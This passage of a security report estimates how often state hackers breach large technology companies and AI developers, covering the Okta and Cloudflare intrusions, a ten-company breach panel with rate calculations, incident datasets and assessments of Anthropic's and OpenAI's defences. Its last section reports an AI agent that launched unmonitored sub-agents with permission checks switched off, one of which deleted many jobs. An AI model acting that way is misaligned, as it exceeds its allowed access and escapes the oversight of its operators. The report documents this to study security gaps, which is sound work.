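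In late November Okta raised its estimate of the share of customers affected from under 1 percent to nearly all. Its staff had tried to re-create a report that the intruders had downloaded, and found that the intruders' copy was larger because they had removed a filter. The full report listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, according to The Record's *Okta security breach affected all customer support system users* (2023). Okta had more than 18,000 customers at the time, and only its federal customers were unaffected. For 99.6 percent of the people listed, the report contained no contact details beyond a name and an email address, a far less serious loss than stolen tokens. Okta later said that an outside firm, Stroz Friedberg, had found no further malicious activity.

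### Three companies with stolen sessions

Of the five customers whose sessions the intruders took over, three have published accounts.

| Company | Date in 2023 | What the intruders did | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | September 29 | Changed a login setting and requested a list of administrators | An employee received an unexpected email about the list |
| BeyondTrust | October 2 | Created a fake service account | Its own monitoring raised an alarm |
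| Cloudflare | October 18 | Got into two employees' Okta accounts | Its own monitoring, more than 24 hours before Okta's warning |

BeyondTrust had the least time to react. An administrator uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes intruders were using the token inside it. BeyondTrust allowed administrators to open Okta's control panel only from company-managed devices, which kept the intruders out of the panel. They switched to Okta's API, which the rule didn't cover, and created an account with a name like those of real backup services. BeyondTrust's staff disabled the account before the intruders could use it (BeyondTrust, 2023).

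1Password was luckier. The Hacker News (2023) reported that the intruders changed and activated a setting that let people log in through the company's Google system. They then asked Okta for a list of administrators, and Okta's automatic email about the request reached the employee whose session they had stolen. According to SC Media, 1Password removed the altered setting, which defeated a second attempt on October 2. In *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, Canahuati (2023) said the company had found no compromise of user data or other sensitive systems.

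Cloudflare also seemed to have escaped. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company had contained the attack before the intruders could establish a lasting presence. They criticized Okta for leaving the intruders in its system for more than two weeks after BeyondTrust's warning.

### The credentials Cloudflare didn't replace

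The Okta breach had also exposed thousands of other Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four because its staff wrongly believed that nobody used them, and the intruders got in with those four. One was a token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki, bug reports and source code. Two were service accounts for parts of that system. The fourth opened a separate cloud environment with no customer data.

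They began testing the credentials on November 14, 2023, and reached the wiki and bug reports the next day. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, gave unusually exact figures for what they opened:

- 36 of about 2.1 million bug reports and other tickets
- 202 of 194,100 wiki pages
- 120 of 11,904 source code repositories, or about 1 percent

The intruders copied 76 of the repositories onto the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether they had then taken the copies off the server, so it assumed they had. These small fractions are only mildly reassuring, because the intruders chose what to read. They searched for material on remote access, passwords and how Cloudflare managed its global network, and they read tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach.

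On November 23 the intruders added one of the stolen service accounts to a group of administrators. An automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. But the intruders had set up a second way in, and their last known activity was the next morning. They went undetected for nine days, compared with six or seven weeks for Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft.

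Other defenses had limited what the intruders could do in those nine days. Cloudflare credited its access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys, which are physical devices needed to log in. The intruders tried but failed to reach a server connected to an unfinished data center in São Paulo, and they could not get into the systems for building and releasing software. The company found no evidence that they had reached customer databases, encryption keys or AI models, and CrowdStrike's separate investigation found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

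The intrusion therefore reached the middle depth, internal code and documents. The same intruders tried several more valuable systems and got into none, which is decent evidence that internal barriers work, though it is only one case. Cloudflare was unwilling to rely much on its logs during the cleanup. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, then replaced that equipment even though the manufacturers found nothing.

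TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data* pointed out that Cloudflare had said in October it had contained the attack. It had contained the part involving the stolen session, but not the whole breach.

### Whether a state broke into Okta

Okta has not attributed the breach of its support system to any state, and no government appears to have done so. Cybersecurity Dive reported in November 2023 that nobody had identified the intruders, and Okta's closing statement doesn't name them. According to The CyberWire (2023), 1Password and Okta's support staff saw similarities to a known hacking campaign, but that is not an attribution to a state. This report therefore doesn't count the Okta breach as a state intrusion and includes it only because of what followed at Cloudflare.

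Cloudflare believed that its November intruder was a "nation state attacker" seeking lasting access to its global network. It based this on work with colleagues in industry and government, but did not name a country or publish its reasons. CrowdStrike confirmed the extent of the intrusion, but Cloudflare didn't say whether CrowdStrike agreed about who was behind it. The case meets the definition of a state intrusion because the victim attributed it to a state. A count that required public agreement from a government or an independent investigator would exclude it.

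Cloudflare wrote about the October and November intruders as if they were the same people. If they were, and if Cloudflare was right that they worked for a state, then a state broke into Okta. But hackers sell and share stolen credentials, so a state could have got the Okta credentials from the people who stole them. The evidence isn't good enough to count the Okta breach as a state intrusion.

### Exposed, entered and deeply compromised

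In both attacks, the number of victims falls with each deeper level of compromise. "Deeply compromised" here means that the intruders reached internal code, documents or tools, a lower level of access than reaching a company's most closely guarded asset.

| Stage | SolarWinds | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | About 33,000 using Orion | More than 18,000 |
| Exposed | Up to 18,000 downloaded the backdoor | 134 had support files taken |
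| Entered | Fewer than 100 | 5 |
| Entered, as a share of exposed | Less than 0.6 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Deeply compromised | At least FireEye and Microsoft | At least Cloudflare |
| Deeply compromised, as a share of entered | Unknown | At least 1 in 5 |

The intruders chose whom to pursue, so most of the 18,000 exposed organizations were safe because nobody wanted what they had. The overall intrusion rate of less than 1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any one exposed company. If, for example, the intruders tried to go further at 110 organizations and succeeded at 100, they would have entered 0.6 percent of the exposed organizations but 91 percent of those they wanted. The second rate is the relevant one for a company that a state wants to rob, but nobody outside the SVR knows its true value.

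Technology companies were among the intruders' targets. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that many of the compromised companies were technology firms, especially ones whose products could be used for further intrusions, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*. Of the six technology companies discussed here (Microsoft, FireEye, Cisco, Intel, Nvidia and VMware), the intruders seriously compromised two, or 33 percent. That figure is probably too high, because serious intrusions are more likely to become known. The true rate for large technology companies is probably between 0.6 and 33 percent.

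The intruders also had limited time for each victim. Microsoft's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 people had worked on the operation. That may be too high, since victims have reasons to emphasize an attacker's strength. But even 1,000 people divided among 100 victims is only ten for each, and Mandia said that FireEye was not a full-time job for the intruders. RAND's highest class of attack also involves 1,000 specialists, but all of them work on a single top priority. A state that badly wanted one developer's model could put much more effort into getting it than the SVR put into FireEye.

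Undetected intrusions would make the true ratios higher. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of address lookups, and companies like Intel could report only what their own searches had found. The Okta ratio also counts all 134 customers, although only some of them had files that contained session tokens. If 50 did, the intruders took over sessions at 10 percent of the customers whose tokens they had.

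The three Okta customers that published accounts are not representative of ordinary companies. All three sell security products, so they have good reason to publicize catching an intruder quickly. The other two victims have not published accounts, so it is not publicly known whether they noticed the intruders in time.

Microsoft and FireEye both belong in a tally of compromised companies, but because they fell to the same supplier attack, they provide less evidence about how often such attacks happen than two unrelated intrusions would. Companies that didn't use the compromised product still belong in the base rate's denominator. Amazon Web Services, for example, said that it did not use Orion and that the intruders had not compromised its services, according to The CyberWire. Leaving it out would make large technology companies look easier to compromise than they are.

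The funnel also starts only after a supplier has been compromised, so calculating an AI developer's annual risk would also require an estimate of how often states compromise its suppliers. Several developers have had supplier incidents, but most companies don't publish a list of the software they run.

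## Counting the cases: how often large technology companies are compromised

A list of famous breaches does not give a rate, because it leaves out the companies that were not breached. Suppose a list contains ten well-known state intrusions into technology companies from 2009 through 2025. Those ten cases would imply a rate of about 3 percent a year if they happened among 20 companies (ten cases in 340 firm-years), but only about 0.06 percent a year if they happened among 1,000.

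If a sample includes only breached companies, each observed for 17 years, the estimated rate can't fall below 1 in 17, or 5.9 percent a year, however safe the rest of the industry is. F5, RSA, Yahoo and SolarWinds are commonly listed because intruders got into them, so they are good evidence of how deep intrusions go but not of how often they happen.

### A panel fixed at the end of 2008

A fairer method is to choose the companies by a rule that ignores breaches, then count the breaches. This count covers the ten most valuable US technology companies at the end of 2008 and runs from January 2009 through December 2025, a total of 170 firm-years. The ranking date is about a year before Google discovered Operation Aurora, so later breaches could not have affected which companies were chosen.

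Nine of the ten companies in the panel are easy to identify from the holdings of the Institutional Index Fund, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its biggest technology holdings on December 31, 2008 were Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Apple, Google, Oracle and Qualcomm. The panel leaves out payment-card networks, which the fund classifies as technology. Qualcomm was the smallest of the nine holdings, and the company itself was worth $59.32 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *QUALCOMM Incorporated (QCOM)*.

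Amazon and the data-storage company EMC were close in value for tenth place. Amazon was worth $21.99 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)*. EMC was worth about $21.1 billion, based on the roughly 2.01 billion shares reported in its annual filing, EMC (2009), and the price of $10.47 per share implied by the fund's holding. This count includes Amazon because it was worth slightly more and was already selling cloud computing. The fund classes Amazon as a consumer company, so following the fund's categories would mean choosing EMC instead. That would add another case, because EMC owned RSA when intruders stole the SecurID seeds. A later test replaces Amazon with EMC.

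Hewlett-Packard split into HP Inc. and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in 2015. The two count as one continuing company in the panel, which keeps the total at 170 firm-years.

The panel has its own bias, since its companies were already among the world's largest and were unusually attractive targets. Its rate is a poor guide to the risk for a small software firm. Choosing today's most valuable companies would be worse, because that choice would rely on hindsight about which companies prospered.

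### Eight intrusions at four companies

Eight cases in the panel meet the definition of a state intrusion. A campaign that hit two panel companies counts once for each, because the unit of analysis is the company.

| Company | Intrusion | Active | Attributed to | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Operation Aurora | 2009 | China | Internal code and documents |
| Google | Tapped data-center links | 2013 or earlier | United States and United Kingdom | Users' private traffic |
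| Hewlett-Packard / HPE | Cloud Hopper | By 2018 | China | Unclear; intruders went on to clients |
| IBM | Cloud Hopper | By 2018 | China | Unclear; intruders went on to clients |
| Microsoft | SolarWinds campaign | 2020 | Russia | Internal code and documents |
| Microsoft | Storm-0558 | 2021 to 2023 | China | Most closely guarded asset |
| HPE | Midnight Blizzard | 2023 | Russia | Staff accounts |
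| Microsoft | Midnight Blizzard | 2023 to 2024 | Russia | Internal code and documents |
| Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm | None counted | | | |

Cloud Hopper was a hacking campaign against companies that run computer systems for other businesses. In December 2018 Reuters reported that Chinese hackers had broken into IBM and HPE and, through them, into their clients' computers. The same day, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over the wider campaign and tied them to China's Ministry of State Security. IBM said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken sensitive corporate data. The evidence linking the campaign to China is strong, but Reuters identified IBM and HPE as victims based on unnamed people familiar with the attacks.

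The table omits several well-known incidents at panel companies. The group that got into Microsoft and Apple in 2013 was probably stealing secrets for profit, Lapsus$ was an extortion gang, and prosecutors never argued that Linwei Ding worked for the Chinese government. Cisco and Intel installed SolarWinds software containing the backdoor but reported no sign that anyone had used it. Counting them would raise the total to ten.

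An empty row means only that no publicly known intrusion into the company meets the definition. Further searching might well find more cases, most likely shallow ones that drew little attention at the time.

### From a count to a yearly rate

The simplest estimate divides the number of cases, n, by the firm-years, T:

rate = n / T = 8 / 170 = 0.047 a year

This formula behaves badly when cases are scarce. Qualcomm has no known case in 17 years, and dividing zero by 17 gives a risk of zero, which nobody should believe. Statisticians often handle this with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate that gives small samples little chance to produce extreme answers. For a count of events over time, it has the effect of adding half a case:

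average estimate = (n + 0.5) / T = 8.5 / 170 = 0.05 a year

The same formula gives 0.5 / 17, or about 3 percent a year, for Qualcomm alone. The extra half case barely changes the rate for the whole panel.

A rate of 0.05 does not mean a 25 percent chance over five years, because some companies will be hit twice. If intrusions arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of getting through t years without one is exp(−rate × t), so:

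chance of at least one in t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

At a rate of 0.05, that is about 5 percent in one year and 22 percent in five years. These figures, and the later ones derived from the table, are original calculations rather than published estimates.

Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The method gives a 90 percent interval of 2.6 to 8.1 percent a year, or 12 to 33 percent over five years. The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample. It assumes that the table is complete and that the cases are unrelated, and both assumptions may be wrong.

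A cruder method is to divide 2009 to 2023 into three five-year periods, which gives 30 company-periods for the ten companies. If Cloud Hopper belongs to the middle period, five of the 30, or 17 percent, contain at least one known intrusion. That is close enough to the formula's 22 percent to suggest that the formula isn't badly misleading.

The start date makes little difference either. Starting the panel in January 2010 would remove Operation Aurora and ten firm-years, and the five-year figure would be 21 percent. The recent record is somewhat worse, with four of the eight cases starting in 2020 or later, years that account for only 60 of the panel's 170 firm-years. If the true rate had never changed, at least four of the eight cases would fall in those years by chance about 30 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a rising rate. Newer disclosure rules could also explain the increase.

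### How often intruders get deep

In most of the eight cases, the intruders did not reach the company's most closely guarded asset. The same formulas give much lower rates if we count only the deeper intrusions.

| Outcome | Cases | Rate a year | Chance in five years | 90 percent interval, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state intrusion | 8 | 5.0% | 22% | 12–33% |
| Internal code and documents, or deeper | 4 | 2.6% | 12% | 5–22% |
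| Most closely guarded asset | 1 | 0.9% | 4% | 0.5–11% |

The bottom row is based only on the Microsoft signing key case. If the surveillance database that intruders reportedly reached at Google in 2009 also counts as one of a company's most closely guarded assets, the five-year figure nearly doubles, to 7 percent. Cloud Hopper could also change the figures, because nobody has said publicly how much of IBM's or HPE's own systems the hackers reached.

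Cases from outside the panel can help show how deep intrusions go, but they should not count toward the rate. Intruders reached the most closely guarded asset at RSA (the seeds), Yahoo (the user database) and SolarWinds (the build system). At F5, FireEye and Cloudflare they reached internal code, documents or tools, and at Twitter they used ordinary staff access. Adding the six panel cases whose depth is clear gives 13 intrusions, of which four (31 percent) reached the most closely guarded asset.

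That share is probably too high for intrusions in general. People remember the theft of RSA's seeds because it was a disaster, while a spy who only read a few mailboxes may not have made the news. Within the panel, the share is one in six of the clear cases, or one in eight of all cases. But the outside cases show that the theft of the Microsoft key wasn't a freak event, since at least four companies whose business depended on guarding one thing lost control of it to a state or to hackers working for one.

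### Correcting for hidden intrusions

The table contains only intrusions that were discovered, made public, and attributed to a state. Dividing the counted rate by the detection share corrects for the intrusions the table omits.

| Detection share | Rate a year | Chance in one year | Chance in five years | 90 percent interval, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every case is public) | 5% | 5% | 22% | 12–33% |
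| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 39% | 22–56% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 18% | 63% | 40–80% |

The choice of row matters more than the statistical uncertainty within each row. Nobody has measured the detection share, but investigators' statistics give some idea of how long spies stay hidden and who finds them.

The best recent figures come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for other companies. The report covers investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before detection, was 14 days across all cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, the malware that F5 taught its customers to look for, lasted an average of 393 days.

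The true median for espionage must be longer, because these figures exclude undetected spies. Mandiant notes that the usual 90 days of logs are far too few for investigating intrusions this long. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that some of these intruders stay on network devices that can't run ordinary security software and leave investigators little to examine. High technology was also the most frequently targeted sector, with 17 percent of the investigations.

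Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of all cases. They learned of it from outsiders in 34 percent and from the attacker, usually through a ransom demand, in the remaining 14 percent. Spies don't tell their victims about an intrusion, so the relevant comparison leaves out that last group. Of the other cases, victims found about 60 percent and outsiders found about 40 percent.

How many did both of them miss? The answer depends on how good outsiders are at spotting what the victim has overlooked. Let p be the chance that a victim finds an intrusion on its own, and q the chance that an outsider catches one that the victim missed. Then p and (1 − p) × q must stand in the ratio 60 to 40:

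- If outsiders catch half of what victims miss, p is 43 percent, and someone discovers 71 percent of all intrusions.
- If outsiders catch only a fifth, p is 23 percent, and someone discovers 38 percent.

Both versions fit Mandiant's figures equally well, so those figures alone can't show which is right. A discovered intrusion enters the table only if it becomes public and a state is named. If half of all discovered intrusions meet both conditions, the detection share is about 0.36 in the first version and 0.19 in the second.

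A detection share between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for large listed companies. The panel's companies have some of the best security teams in the world and have duties to investors, which is a reason for a higher share. But Mandiant's split covers every kind of attacker, and criminals are easier to notice than spies, which is a reason for a lower one. The earlier cases also suggest a low share, since few of the twenty or more other companies that Google said the Aurora attackers had targeted came forward, and most SolarWinds victims didn't either. The experts RAND interviewed, who thought the vast majority of highly resourced attacks stay secret, might put it lower still. At a share of 0.1, the five-year chance of a breach would be 92 percent.

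The correction should vary with the depth of the intrusion. Companies can keep quiet about a shallow intrusion, as HPE did at first in 2023, but the theft of something customers rely on is harder to hide. If most hidden intrusions are shallow, multiplying the rate for the most closely guarded asset by four would overstate that rate. It could also understate it, because the most skilled intruders may be the most likely to get deep and the hardest to notice. The evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger.

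None of the eight cases began in 2024 or 2025, which may only reflect late discovery. Dropping both years from the panel leaves eight cases in 150 firm-years and raises the five-year figure from 22 to 25 percent. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about cases that never become public.

### One attack, several companies

The multi-year formula treats intrusions as independent, but many of these cases are related. Cloud Hopper hit two panel companies. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft and HPE in the same year, and the Russian agency behind it had already been inside Microsoft during the SolarWinds campaign. Analysts have also found a possible connection between Storm-0558 and the group behind Aurora.

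Microsoft alone accounts for three of the eight cases. If all ten companies faced the same risk, eight cases distributed at random would leave six or more companies untouched only about 9 percent of the time. This suggests, but does not prove, that some companies face more risk than others. Microsoft's risk would obviously be higher because it runs email and login systems for governments, so a spy who gets into Microsoft can read its customers' secrets as well as the company's own.

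The results under different assumptions, all before any correction for hidden cases, are as follows.

| Change to the count | Cases | Firm-years | Rate a year | Chance in five years | 90 percent interval, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 170 | 5.0% | 22% | 12–33% |
| Remove Microsoft | 5 | 153 | 3.6% | 16% | 7–27% |
| Merge cases from the same campaign | 6 | 170 | 3.8% | 17% | 8–28% |
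| Remove Microsoft and merge campaigns | 4 | 153 | 2.9% | 14% | 5–24% |
| Merge cases from the same or possibly related groups | 4 | 170 | 2.6% | 12% | 5–22% |
| Drop Cloud Hopper and the tapped links | 5 | 170 | 3.2% | 15% | 7–25% |
| Add Cisco and Intel | 10 | 170 | 6.2% | 27% | 16–38% |
| Replace Amazon with EMC | 9 | 161 | 5.9% | 26% | 15–37% |

The EMC row stops counting in September 2016, when Dell bought the company.

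The five-year figure stays between 12 and 27 percent under any single change, so it is fairly stable for an estimate based on eight cases. The detection share matters more than any of these choices. With a detection share of one half, the five-year figure is about 25 percent even when Microsoft is excluded and campaigns are merged.

Merging HPE's and IBM's Cloud Hopper cases makes sense for estimating how often new campaigns begin. But both companies were breached, and a company estimating its own risk should count every breach, even when several came from the same campaign. For that purpose the central estimate should stay near 5 percent.

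Because of the links between them, the eight cases contain only about as much information as four to six unrelated ones, so the interval should be wider. A rough adjustment keeps the rate near 5 percent but bases the relative uncertainty on four groups of cases instead of eight separate ones. This widens the five-year interval from 12 to 33 percent to 9 to 39 percent.

Links between cases also affect the combined risk to several companies. Suppose five AI developers each face a 5 percent risk of a breach this year. If the risks are independent, the chance that a state gets into at least one of them is about 23 percent. If the risk comes entirely from a shared supplier, and one attack on it would breach all five, the chance is only 5 percent, but no developer would be spared. Real companies fall somewhere between these two cases.

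Removing Microsoft from the panel does not necessarily give a better estimate for AI developers. Microsoft runs email for many governments and AI developers don't, which is a reason to exclude it. But developers increasingly hold other organizations' confidential material, and their own models are a valuable target of a kind that Qualcomm and Oracle never had. The panel's average combines very attractive targets with less attractive ones, and the count doesn't show where a given developer falls among them.

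### What the incident datasets can add

Researchers have been recording cyber incidents for years, in databases far larger than a table of eight. When the Council on Foreign Relations launched its own tracker, it complained in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that there was no good data on which types of attack were most frequent. Much more data exists now, but the databases use different rules for which incidents to include.

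| Dataset | What it includes | Size or period | Main gaps for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuRepoC | Publicly reported breaches with a political dimension; since February 2023, all incidents at critical infrastructure | 3,416 incidents, 2000 to 2024 | Omits unreported cases; main file counts incidents, not victims |
| Council on Foreign Relations tracker | Publicly known operations with a suspected state sponsor | Since 2005; timeline runs to 2023 | Favors English-speaking countries; mixes espionage with other attacks |
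| CSIS timeline | State actions, espionage, and attacks with losses above $1 million | Since 2006 | Picks significant incidents; describes them in prose |
| University of Maryland | Events of any motive with an identifiable victim and a visible effect | 16,382 events since 2014 | Mostly crime; excludes attacks without an observable effect |

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) comes closest to the definition used here. It counts only incidents that violated a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its *Codebook* (2023) includes a foiled attack only if the intruders got into the network at some point. EuRepoC's *Methodology* classes an incident as political if it affects state institutions, has a state behind it or a political motive, or becomes a public political issue. It also says the database may be missing many incidents because nobody detected or disclosed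 them.

Counting incidents instead of victims can give a very different picture. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, reports that EuRepoC recorded slightly fewer operations against EU targets in 2025 than in the previous year, but more affected targets. Judged by operations alone, the risk fell, yet the average potential victim was more likely to be affected. The SolarWinds campaign was likewise one operation but a separate breach for each company it reached. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* comes with an additional file that gives each affected organization its own row, which makes it the right file for estimating how often a company is compromised.

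The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists only operations with a suspected state sponsor, which excludes ordinary crime, but it includes defaced websites and attacks that only overload a service, neither of which requires access to a company's network. It counted 76 operations in 2019, most of them espionage. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea sponsored 77 percent of all the operations in the tracker. The Council warns that its reliance on English-language reporting inflates the share of victims in English-speaking countries, and that intelligence agencies and security firms know of cases they don't publish.

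CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025), a timeline from a Washington research institute, invites readers to email incidents it has missed. This is a sensible way to keep a record of important events, but it makes the timeline a poor sample of intrusions. It includes the famous ones but may miss a quiet theft of documents from a company that never estimated its financial loss.

*The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) reviews 13 existing datasets and concludes that none is broad, transparent and systematic enough for comparisons across attackers, sectors and regions. It judges the Council's tracker and the CSIS timeline poorly suited to statistical work because both favor strategically important events over complete coverage. The Maryland database is broader, and criminals account for 74.5 percent of its events.

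The search method also affects the results. Until 2025, Harry and colleagues used software that watched a list of news sites, security blogs and similar sources, which they chose and regularly updated. They then added a service that monitors media in more than 65 languages, and the US share of recorded events fell from 48.8 percent to 36.9 percent. They think the fall mostly reflects better coverage abroad, which would mean the older data made attacks look more concentrated on the United States than they were.

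None of these datasets can replace the panel, because they list only the organizations that were hit, not all those at risk. EuRepoC's total averages about 137 incidents a year worldwide, but calculating a company's yearly risk would also require knowing how many comparable companies there were and how many of the incidents hit them.

The datasets are more useful for checking the panel's case table. Searching their victim records for each of the ten companies, including subsidiaries and former names, could turn up intrusions that the table misses. Each new case would raise the yearly rate by about 0.6 percentage points, so three would raise it from 5 to nearly 7 percent and the five-year chance from 22 to 29 percent. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the table is complete, because the datasets draw on much the same news reports and official statements as the table, and all of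 them miss intrusions that never became public.

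## How well AI developers are protected, according to assessors and their own reports

The ten large technology companies in the panel had about one publicly known state intrusion per 20 firm-years. That rate is a fair starting point for a frontier AI developer only if the developer is about as well defended as those companies. The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are no better defended and may be somewhat worse. Anthropic has written that stopping the most capable state attackers would take more security than it has achieved.

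### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A developer at that level can likely keep out criminal gangs, but not a leading intelligence service.

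Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former US official who ran the White House response to SolarWinds, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match the risks they describe. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to," Mehta reported.

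Anthropic disputed the paper's characterization, saying RAND had conducted the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the scale, so Anthropic's objection is the clearest public sign that RAND also assigned the ratings. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

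The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see much of what SL3 requires. They might learn from former employees and published policies whether a company has an insider threat program, but they are much less likely to learn whether two independent layers of security really protect the weights. An outside assessor might miss a control that works or give credit for one that doesn't, so the true level could be higher or lower than the reported one.

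The dispute over whether Anthropic meets SL3 matters little for state intrusions. Meeting SL3 mostly affects how well the company resists criminals and disgruntled employees. Withstanding states requires SL4, which Anthropic hasn't claimed to have reached.

The rating also doesn't show that AI developers are worse defended than the companies in the panel, since those companies have no public rating on the same scale. The thefts of Microsoft's signing key and RSA's seeds suggest that many large companies would also fall short of SL4. If nearly every large company would, learning that a particular one does should barely change an estimate of its breach risk. Suppose that 95 percent of companies breached in a given year are below SL4, as are 90 percent of those not breached. Learning that a company is below SL4 would then raise its estimated chance of a breach that year from 5 percent to only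 about 5.3 percent.

### What Anthropic has written about its own security

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The company protects its most capable models under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that bar.

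In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic had set out the exclusions more exactly. ASL-3 does not cover state programs that specifically target the company, the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders." Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This presumably includes many of the engineers and researchers who work on its models.

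This helps to explain the reported rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a written standard that leaves out insiders with access to the weights falls a little short of it. Anthropic may do more in practice than its standard requires.

The standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It first released models under ASL-3 the same month. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic found it could not meet the original requirement in time, though it called the revision minor.

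Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible, as a victim's admission of a breach usually is. Its claim that no other developer does better is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks and the claim makes its own position look normal. The claim is least certain for Google, which has been rebuilding its defenses against state hackers since Operation Aurora.

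The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions although it now had much more to lose. The company has an unreleased internal model, Model 2, which it describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others, and attackers can use better AI models too. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting at its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly.

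### Anthropic's controls and the attacks they resemble

Anthropic lists ten notable security controls in its risk reports. Most of them address something that went wrong at one of the earlier victims.

| Control | What it does | A related earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Staff need a physical device to log in | Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of a Microsoft account with no second login step |
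| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run anything else | An RSA employee opened a booby-trapped spreadsheet |
| Approved devices only | Other devices can't log in to systems that hold weights | Microsoft connected an engineer's compromised device to its network |
| Approved network locations | Sensitive systems reject stolen logins used from elsewhere | Intruders used tokens from Okta's support files |
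| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | A stolen session soon stops working | Storm-0558 posed as a Microsoft engineer for months |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must agree to any access to weights | A Twitter engineer looked up thousands of users for Saudi Arabia |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate more and less sensitive systems | The Aurora intruders moved from one Google employee's computer to those of software developers |
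| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual activity | Hewlett Packard Enterprise missed intruders for about seven months |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can save weights outside the protected area | Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal account |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice | None; keys and seeds are tiny |

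This is a sensible list, and a company that applied all ten everywhere would be harder to steal from than most of the earlier victims. But several of those victims had the right rule and did not apply it everywhere. Microsoft's rule requiring a second login step did not cover its old test system, and BeyondTrust's rule about devices did not cover Okta's API. A rule requiring approved devices would not have protected Microsoft when its engineer was compromised, because Microsoft had approved the device.

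Anthropic keeps most of the exceptions to its controls secret. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, according to ai.rud.is. That is reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell how much of the company the controls cover.

In October 2024 Anthropic had published a longer list of planned measures, including decoy model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone accessed them, regular searches of its offices for listening devices, and simulated attacks by outside specialists. The later lists leave these out. Anthropic may have dropped some of them, or it may prefer not to disclose them.

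### What Anthropic failed to notice

The August report also describes failures in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI models. Anthropic uses separate systems to detect hackers, so these failures are indirect evidence about intrusions, but they show how long a gap can go unnoticed at a fast-growing developer.

In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and nobody was monitoring any of them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, and a careful spy would try not to leave such a sign. The company has since added controls that would very likely prevent a repeat, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every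 employee or all activity on its sensitive computers.

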